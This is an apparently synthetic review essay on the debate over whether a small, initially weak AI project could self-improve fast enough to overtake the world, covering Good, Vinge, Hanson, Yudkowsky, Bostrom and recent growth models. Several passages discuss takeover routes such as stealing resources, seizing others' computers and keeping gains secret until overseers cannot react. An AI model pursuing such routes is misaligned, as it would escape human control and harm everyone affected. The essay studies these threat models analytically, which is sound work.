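# Can a Weaker Agent Outmatch Far More Capable Ones? The Argument About Young AI and the Evidence For and Against It

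## What the question asks and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines pass human ability and keep improving until people cannot keep up. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads, "fairly rapidly", from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Some writers also claim that the explosion would start in a single project with little money and few machines, whose AI might at first be less able than the people who built it. This claim is much stronger than the general idea and much more disputed.

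The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the argument is false, gave its most compact statement in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced under the title *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his scenario, which takes days to months, one AI system and a small supporting team start "with resources that are tiny on a global scale". The team finds and applies a big innovation in the architecture of AI software. The improved AI helps the team find several related innovations, and together these make the AI better than the rest of the world combined at theft, innovation, or some mixture of the two. The AI can gain resources directly through theft or use innovation to become "smarter", by which Hanson means better at a wide range of mental tasks with the same resources. Its holdings grow until it is more powerful than the whole economy outside,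 and it takes over the world.

Hanson likens the story to the plot of a super-villain comic book. More usefully, he says believers must assume that a very powerful set of architectural innovations exists, that nobody has found it yet, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He then gives fifteen counter-arguments, including that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites make a weaker case than his confident list suggests.

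### Three ways to be weak

In Hanson's sentence, "tiny" describes resources. Readers can easily take it to mean other kinds of weakness, and this mistake causes a lot of confusion in the debate.

An agent is *resource-weak* if it has far less money, hardware, people or territory than its opponent, whatever its ability. Two programmers competing with a bank's software department of several thousand people are resource-weak, even if they are better programmers than anyone at the bank.

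An agent is *initially weak* if it starts out less able than its opponent but improves faster. For example, a nine-year-old might lose to her father at chess every week but study every evening while he doesn't. She may well beat him at eleven, and by then she is the stronger player.

An agent is *weak overall* if it is less able than its opponent at nearly everything, though it may know of one flaw. For example, suppose a locksmith's neighbour can't pick locks but has seen the locksmith put a spare key under a flowerpot. He can get into the locksmith's house but no other, and he loses his advantage as soon as the locksmith moves the key.

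Evidence for one of these need not support another. If the two programmers win the bank's customers, their success is a reason to think that skill can make up for a lack of money, but not that beginners catch up with experts. The neighbour's visit has no bearing on either point. The AI in the classic argument has few resources and is often weak at first, but by the time it wins, it is more capable than everybody else. So a contest in which the inferior player wins while still inferior is evidence about a different danger. That danger may be more pressing, since it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but such a contest should not count as evidence for one.

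### From an expensive machine to a cheap one

Early writers started with an expensive machine rather than an AI with few resources. The statistician I. J. Good, who gave the intelligence explosion its name, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketched a route. Good thought the main problem was perhaps to give a machine "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a "baby Newton". They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

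Good's account is only partly an early story about an initially weak starter. It starts with the lizard, but people make all the improvements between the lizard and Newton, paying more at each stage, and the machine takes over the design work only after it has reached the level of a genius. Good also did not picture one project overtaking the rest. He supposed that America and Russia might build the first two machines, which would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, and he thought it desirable to eventually have a single machine under United Nations control.

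The famous version of the argument is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good expected to instruct it much as one instructs a child. He estimated that simulating every neuron of a brain, at $10 each, might cost $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, which was a thousandth of one estimate of John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, but no reader in 1965 would have called a project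 with even that budget resource-weak.

One remark in the paper supports the case for a small starter. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if somebody could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. If so, a project that reached human level would need only about as much money again to go far beyond it. But he gave no derivation, and a rich rival that reached human level a month later could go beyond it for the same price.

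Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought a small change could trigger a runaway in machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" once technology had produced minds greater than human. The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, one of whom he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". His only analogy for what would follow a day or two later, or a month or two, was the rise of humankind. But the machine itself would not necessarily be small. Vinge thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, and one of his routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network that "wakes up" along with its users.

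Vinge came closest to describing an agent with few resources in a thought experiment where captors lock you in your house with a thin data link to the outside and think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", meaning weak compared with other superhuman minds, not with people. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond a faster human-equivalent mind, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. The prisoner has few resources but starts with a human mind and a millionfold advantage in speed, while a seed AI that has not yet reached human level has neither advantage.

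In 1998 Hanson tried to organise a proper examination of Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that thirteen did so, that Vinge answered them, and that for two weeks in September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

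The posts discuss small starters more than that complaint suggests. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", roughly an abrupt transition, from a "soft" or gradual one. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", meaning a sudden change spread over many networked parts, with no single project in front. His second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people would never manage the complexity of large software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about how to build a self-improving AI, was much bolder. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, with the Singularity following "between one hour and one year later". He and Hanson also disagreed over whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, supported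 the idea of an explosion.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, asked in effect who the AI's opponent is. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet firms build them. Markets, writing, law and money already let people form organisations that do what no individual could. If that is right, an AI that outthinks the cleverest person alive has still not outmatched humanity, and Good's definition, which compares the machine with "any man", requires much less of the machine than Hanson's scenario does.

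*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published in 1999 and revised in 2000, describes the initially weak AI in full. It centers on a *seed AI*, a program "initially dumber than human" that rewrites its own design to become cleverer, then uses that gain to rewrite itself again, until it passes the human level. The machine improves itself from below human level, whereas in Good's sketch people did that work. Yudkowsky named Eurisko as the best existing example. This program, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design.

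Yudkowsky planned a large effort to build the seed AI, even though it would start out weak. "A true mind is simply too complex to be developed by any one project", he wrote, at least with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers around the world to develop the core architecture as open-source software, a commercial AI industry to grow up around it, and rented supercomputers for the final run. In a note added after his Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he called much of the document obsolete: an AI industry might be unnecessary, the institute no longer planned to work in the open, and "a private research team" would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might be possible with fewer resources than he had thought. He had not built one, and he kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than expected.

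So an AI that starts out weak and has few resources became part of the plan with a revised estimate of how hard the work would be. The revision was not based on an experiment. Hanson describes much the same starting point, with one system and a small team.

### The terms of the argument

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. Ordinary learning lacks this feature. For example, a program that gets better at chess by playing does not get better at designing chess programs. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers describes the loop as each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines that make themselves smarter and then spot further opportunities for improvement.

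Recursive self-improvement does not always lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI's first round of redesign adds 10 points to some measure of its ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds twice as much as the one before, the total has no limit. Only in the second case would the AI leave others far behind. The time each round takes also matters, because even growing gains could arrive decades apart.

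A *local takeoff*, or "foom", is a jump in ability by one project, within weeks or less (Hanson allows months), that leaves the rest of the world behind. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes an AI with enormous computing power that considers hundreds of alternative decision algorithms and better computing structures, and goes abruptly from near-human intelligence to superintelligence. A takeoff can be fast without being local, as in Vinge's favoured scenario, which was very fast. In their long debate of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether takeoff would be local.

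A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. No level of intelligence is therefore decisive by itself. A machine that could have taken over a world without computers might be unable to take over its own, where it could face a thousand other machines nearly as good.

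Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it; this is close to Vinge's prisoner. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, notes that such a collective does best on tasks that divide into parts, and that adding members or organising them better can improve it. A *quality* superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

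The forms differ in how many resources an AI needs at the start. Each extra member of a collective needs hardware, and Sullivan views human civilisation as already a very large collective, so an AI with few resources would find it hard to win on numbers before it had acquired other people's machines. A gain in quality could in principle come from better software alone, which is why Hanson's scenario begins with an architectural discovery rather than a purchase of computers.

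### Four claims in a chain

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's argument as a set of numbered premises, one of which is that if anybody develops superintelligence, some superintelligent agent is likely to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. For an agent that starts small, that one premise covers four claims:

1. The agent gains ability quickly.
2. Its rivals do not share the gain.
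3. The agent turns ability into power.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The scenario requires all four claims to hold. If each has a nine in ten chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about two in three. At seven in ten each, it falls to about one in four. These figures are only illustrations, and the claims depend on each other. For example, a jump that takes a week gives rivals less time to copy it, and governments less time to react, than one that takes five years.

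The case for a quick gain rests on recursive self-improvement, added hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists all three as reasons why AIs might pass the human level very quickly. None of them is specific to a small project, since a government laboratory could run the same self-improvement loop on more machines.

The claim about rivals would have failed under Yudkowsky's original plan, because the core architecture was meant to be open for anyone to copy. It became plausible only when he replaced the open project with a private one. Hanson's version also depends on secrecy, and on the discovery being large enough to outweigh everything the rest of the world finds out in the meantime.

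An AI can have great ability without having much power. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson pointed out that people have always had many more ideas than they can carry out, and that the rate at which society can absorb changes has long limited growth. An AI with a thousand brilliant designs and no factory would face the same limit. It could get around this by stealing working resources, but, as Hanson's own description allows, the rest of the world spends effort on protecting itself from theft.

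An initially weak AI is easiest to stop at the beginning, when its keepers are still more capable than it is and own the machines it runs on. But they have to notice that there is something to stop. Good counted on a docile machine that would explain how to control it. Vinge's researchers thought they were adjusting a few parameters, so they would not have known to ask how to control it.

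## Whether self-improvement lets a small project overtake the world

To overtake the world, a small project has to grow faster than the world does for long enough to catch up. People who think this could happen expect the faster growth to come from self-improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued over this with numbers in the email discussion of September 1998, using figures about computer chips.

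### Doubling times that keep halving

Hanson copied an illustration from Yudkowsky's website to the list. Computer speed had been doubling every couple of years through the work of researchers whose brains didn't get any faster. If computers of human ability took over the research, they would need two years to double computer speed. They would then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling would take two years of their own time but only one calendar year. The doubling after that would take six months, the next three months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computing power would become infinite four years after the start.

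In an answer included in the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson called the passage the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, and asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the thinking power of all humanity, it should have shrunk since 1930, because the population had tripled. If it depended on the number of people working on hardware, it should have shrunk as that number grew over half a century. Hanson believed the doubling time hadn't shrunk, but he asked whether anyone on the list had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of chip researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

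*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites figures that economists have since produced, which show that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because firms added enough labour and capital to compensate, so the same two-year doubling came to require roughly eighteen times the effort. A computer that thinks faster is not quite the same as a bigger staff, but on the evidence we have, Hanson was right that more research effort had not made the doublings come faster.

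Damien Sullivan made the related point that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the loop Yudkowsky described had been running for years. Sullivan expected it to go further but saw no reason why the result should be explosive rather than exponential.

Yudkowsky replied that he had offered an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument or a forecast. He called it implausible as a scenario because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He thought the real course of events would be more abrupt, because the illustration left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His general point, that once technology can enhance intelligence the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened, is still true, but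 it leaves open how strong that dependence is. The illustration also describes the whole planet's computers speeding up, not a small project's, and by "explosive growth" Hanson meant sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy.

The two had disagreed a week earlier about what progress in AI consists of, and this bears more directly on small projects. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, an email of 10 September, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the history of AI was a few big wins, Eurisko among them, "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson answered that half a dozen big insights would fit on one page, and that anyone who read it would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly untrue, he argued, most of the skill had to lie in many small insights that take years to learn. He added that Eurisko's author, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that most of the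 big wins had already been made and had turned to collecting small pieces of knowledge by the thousand. A small team might well be the first to find one big insight, but it is much less likely to be the first to find thousands of small ones.

### Engelbart's toolmakers and the debate of 2008

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its tools are good for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps every improvement to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He said that tools had often improved one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually ran out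 quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He led a skilled team in this work for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough, Engelbart's team should have outpaced everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

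Engelbart's case is fair evidence about teams of people with few resources. His team was small and clearly ahead in its field, and its lead in tools brought it neither money nor power. Yudkowsky explained why the case is weaker evidence about AI. He thought the decisive factor was how directly a competitor's output can be used to improve the competitor itself. Engelbart's engineers got better screens and editors, but they designed with the same brains in 1968 as in 1962. In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky had described human history as A optimised by B, and a seed AI as C optimised by C. Evolution shaped brains, and brains shaped tools, but nobody could use the tools to build a better brain and then set that brain to work on the next one.

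Yudkowsky's main evidence that better brains matter so much was the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that if gains in intelligence became exponentially harder to find, evolution should have needed far longer for each gain than for the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Still, if evolution got steady returns from improving brains without any foresight, a designer that understands its own workings might get better returns.

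Hanson accepted that humans had displaced chimpanzees, but his 1998 email had pointed out that the early modern humans known as Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold within a few years. Past breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth rather than causing overnight jumps, and even the "sudden" ones were sudden only on a scale of a million years. He also noticed that winners had shared more of their gains over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but farming and industry spread to many peoples. Hanson attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily.

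I think the most important difference between the chimpanzee case and a software project is that a project's work can leak. A rival laboratory can copy it by hiring away an engineer, reading a paper or stealing a file, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the human brain however long they watched people use it.

Hanson listed other things that keep competitors close together. If competitors buy inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. Shared standards make leaks easier to use, and quality varies less when it depends on many small choices than on a few crucial ones. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including one that favours the front-runner. An AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs. The two men largely agreed about which factors decide the outcome but disagreed about how large each would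 be. A later section scores the predictions that followed.

### When both sides grow by the same law

A simple equation shows what would have to be true. Let *I* be an agent's ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly present ability feeds further improvement. *I* is hard to define. When Yudkowsky spoke of billions of times human power, Hanson objected that machines already beat people by that much at arithmetic, and proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn. For the calculations below, *I* can simply mean the total ability to get research done, from both skill and hardware.

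If *p* is below 1, improvement continues but the percentage gain shrinks, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and ability becomes infinite at a finite time

t* = I₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

where *I₀* is the starting ability. (To get this, divide both sides by *I^p* and integrate, which gives I^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt. The left side reaches zero, and so *I* becomes infinite, at t*.) Yudkowsky's halving series is the case *p* = 2 with *k* = ¼ per year, and the formula duly gives four years.

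Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the law must break down before any such date, perhaps after enormous growth or perhaps quite early.

Suppose the world and a small project both grow under the same law, with *p* = 2 and *k* = 1 per year. The world starts at *I₀* = 1 and reaches infinity after one year. The project starts at 0.001 and would need 1,000 years to do the same. After the first year, it has grown by only about 0.1 percent.

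If both parties grow by the same law, the smaller one reaches each level later than the larger one, so it can never get ahead. The ratio between them stays fixed when *p* = 1, and the larger party pulls away when *p* is above 1. The relative gap narrows only when *p* is below 1. For example, with *p* = ½ and *k* = 1 per year, the same project reaches about 83% of the world's level after twenty years, but it never overtakes the world, and there is no explosion. This is a problem for the classic argument, because the strong feedback that makes an explosion possible also makes a small start a greater handicap.

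A small project therefore needs a better law of its own. With *p* = 2, a project a thousand times smaller needs a *k* more than a thousand times larger to reach infinity first. Weaker feedback reduces the advantage it needs. At *p* = 1.39, a value that comes up below, a factor of about 15 is enough. The project also has to keep its better *k* to itself, because if the world adopts it, both follow the same law again and the larger one wins.

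### When the small project has a better law

Suppose that growth is exponential, that the world's ability doubles every 15 years, and that a project starts at one millionth of it. To catch up, the project needs about 20 more doublings than the world, because 20 doublings multiply ability by about a million. If the project doubles its ability every year, it catches up after about 21 years. If it doubles every month, it needs about 20 months. A modest advantage in growth rate helps very little, since a project that doubles every ten years would need about 600 years.

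A project that starts at a millionth of the world's size can therefore overtake it fairly soon if it grows fast enough. This is the strongest point in favor of the small-project argument, and comparing sizes alone doesn't refute it. But the fast growth has to last until the project catches up. A project that doubles monthly for ten months and then slows to the world's pace ends up at about a thousandth of the world's size, which might make its owners very rich but would not let them dominate anyone.

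Copying makes it much harder for the project to overtake the world. Suppose that each time the project doubles, the world copies part of the improvement and gains a fraction of a doubling on top of its own growth.

| Share of each doubling that the world copies | Time to draw level if the project doubles yearly | Time to draw level if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 years | 20 months |
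| Half | 46 years | 3.4 years |
| 90% | about 600 years | 18 years |
| 95% | never | 37 years |

The shares are invented, and a single trick would rarely improve everything the world does by the same proportion. But the table shows how much the argument depends on secrecy. With monthly doubling, the project still wins within four years if half of its discoveries leak. If 90% leak, governments have most of two decades to notice.

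A project also gains from any delay before the world copies its methods. If the world copies everything six months late, a project that doubles monthly gains six doublings on the world, a factor of 64, and then the gap stops closing. A project that started at a millionth would stall at about one part in 16,000. To catch up, it would have to keep its methods secret for 20 months.

Assuming that the world doubles only every 15 years also favours the small project, which has to outgrow other AI developers as well as factories and farms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that if the trends of the time continued, total AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from added computing hardware and 10 from more efficient models. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At 25-fold a year,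 AI research effort would double about every two and a half months. The project that doubles yearly would fall further behind, and even the one that doubles monthly would need about two years and eight months to make up a millionfold gap. These are estimates of a trend and could easily be too high, but fast progress in AI generally raises the growth rate that any one project must exceed.

### Whether returns on thinking diminish

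This arithmetic assumes a growth law. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked which law is true. The key quantity, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He compared the problem to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. That reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. It kept growing when the average was above 1 and died away when it was below 1.

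In Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile, each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, and the reaction rate doubled every two minutes. With the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not come late. Whether growth sustains itself is therefore a separate question from how long each round takes. Yudkowsky thought that Fermi could run his pile safely because he understood uranium, and that nobody understood minds well enough to do similar calculations for an AI.

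Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only as the logarithm of the work put in, as it does in many search problems. If 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of performance, reinvesting those 3 raises performance to about 3.001, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI speeds up growth smoothly, and no single AI matters much beside an economy of seven billion people. In the "intelligence explosion", the first AI with good enough returns rewrites its software, buys or steals far more hardware, and then invents its own manufacturing technology. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion but left the returns as an open problem, and asked each side to say which observations would prove it wrong.

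Thorstad's paper is a long argument against the intelligence explosion. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and disputes only the assumption about growth. An explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating across many orders of magnitude, whereas most growth that starts fast later flattens out. Thorstad thinks a claim that unusual needs correspondingly strong evidence.

He argues that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research in the United States yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AIs would face the same difficulty, because the easy ideas are found first and the remaining ones are harder for any researcher.

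Bottlenecks also limit the gain. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Computing has physical limits too, such as heat, energy and the size of atoms.

Finally, Thorstad points to measurements suggesting that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

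He then disputes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's only support for this is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it conflates intelligence with skill at design, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both points seem right to me, and Chalmers's example can't support a claim about a long chain of redesigns.

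Some of the other points are weaker than they look. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and whether progress looks linear depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure that grows exponentially, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish is now a candidate. But computing budgets also grew exponentially over the same years, so self-improvement may not be the cause. The argument from the last tenth still allows a tenfold speed-up, which would be dramatic.

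Diminishing returns don't settle the matter either. If ideas get twice as hard to find while the number of researchers quadruples, progress speeds up. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already assume that ideas get harder to find. The outcome then depends on whether the difficulty or the number of researchers grows faster, which economists have tried to measure.

### Can software improve itself without more hardware?

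Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops by which AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. Each has a longer time lag than the one before. If an explosion needs all three, it also needs an industry to make the chips. A small project can rewrite its own software but can't build chip factories, so it could overtake the world this way only if better software were enough by itself.

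*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent treatment. Its 22 authors include AI company staff and academics. It models software quality *A* as growing at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)·E^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do all the research, better software means proportionately more or better researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation then becomes the growth law above, with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

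Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate from the history of three subfields of AI that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *p* is about 1.39, and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of four and a half months, so nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point AI progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

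This partly answers Thorstad, because progress accelerates in this model even though ideas get harder to find. But the uncertainty ranges are wide, and two of the three include values of *r* below 1, at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing hardware was growing fast. Some software improvements help only on big machines, so *r* would probably be lower for a project whose hardware stayed the same. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise *r*. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers also applies here, though less strongly, because the estimates describe past progress and would have to hold for another nine doublings. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, and they say that actual gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

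METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, published a similarly cautious piece by two people who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). That paper avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" where it can, because people use it for everything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. It examines when AI would be enough to keep accelerating AI progress without any more people or hardware from outside. Fully automating research does not guarantee this. The two writers call their own numerical estimates "very loose". They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

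A small project's most important bottleneck is hardware for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether more thinking can replace more experiments. A software-only explosion is possible if it can, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too fast. If it can't, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have started one.

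Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing can replace research staff by looking at how four AI companies changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 favours an intelligence explosion). Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current systems, which keep getting bigger. It gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. I would not put much weight on either number, because the whole data set has 27 observations and the paper assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.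 The paper does show that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work on a large scale.

That matters more to a small project than to a large company. If experiments have to be nearly as big as the largest systems, a project with a hundredth of the leader's hardware can run only a hundredth as many, however clever its AI is. It could avoid this limit only by finding a kind of AI that doesn't need such experiments, which is the architectural discovery that Hanson says believers must assume.

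Even if thinking can replace experiments, having few machines is still a heavy handicap, because the AI researchers themselves need hardware to run on. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that a project with the same software as the leader but a hundredth of the hardware runs a hundredth of the researchers, and its software improves about 630 times more slowly (100 to the power 1.4). That probably overstates the penalty. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ can't exceed 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way, and in that case the project is at most 100 times slower. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's machines could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as today's systems. Such a developer may be small compared with the world economy, but it has far more resources than the small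 team Hanson describes.

In these models, starting with little ability is less of an obstacle than having few resources. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplifying progress starts when each gain in research ability produces enough further progress to outweigh the rising difficulty, rather than when an AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. An AI could in principle meet this condition while still less able than people at most things, and a much more intelligent one could fail to meet it. However, the condition applies to the whole research system, including the laboratory, its staff and its machines, so a seed AI does not meet it by itself.

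The time each round of improvement takes sets another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that ability can't become infinite at a finite date unless that time rapidly shrinks towards zero. The smooth equations leave this out because they treat every gain as feeding back at once. If no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month, the doublings speed up for a little under four years and then continue at one a month. That is still extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, and a rival a few months behind stays a few months behind. A major training run can currently take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model between runs.

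Forecasts of how much self-improvement will speed up AI progress vary widely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will cancel much of the gain as developers add more agents and hardware, so that progress will look closer to linear in hindsight. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a middle position, estimating that software alone would deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates, though it says this involves a good deal of guesswork. A three-year gain would greatly help a company already at the front, but it would be far too small for a project that starts a millionfold behind to catch up.

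A small project has one quick way to overcome its lack of hardware, which is to take other people's. If it seized a thousand times as much computing power as it owned, it would gain ten doublings, half of what it needs to close a millionfold gap. To do this while still small, it would already have to be better at breaking into computers than their owners are at defending them.

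## How much speed, copying and better thinking are worth

An AI might be better than people at breaking into computers, or at many other tasks, without redesigning itself. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists the advantages a mind might have because it runs on a computer. Such a mind could think faster than people, copy itself, pass skills from one copy to the next and avoid some common errors in human reasoning. If these advantages are large enough, a small project could win without the growth loop discussed above.

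### Faster thought still has to wait

Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking every year. He says such a mind would outcompete any slower mind with equal skills and resources. An AI with fewer resources would need a much bigger advantage. At the millionfold speed of Vinge's prisoner, a year of thinking would take about half a minute.

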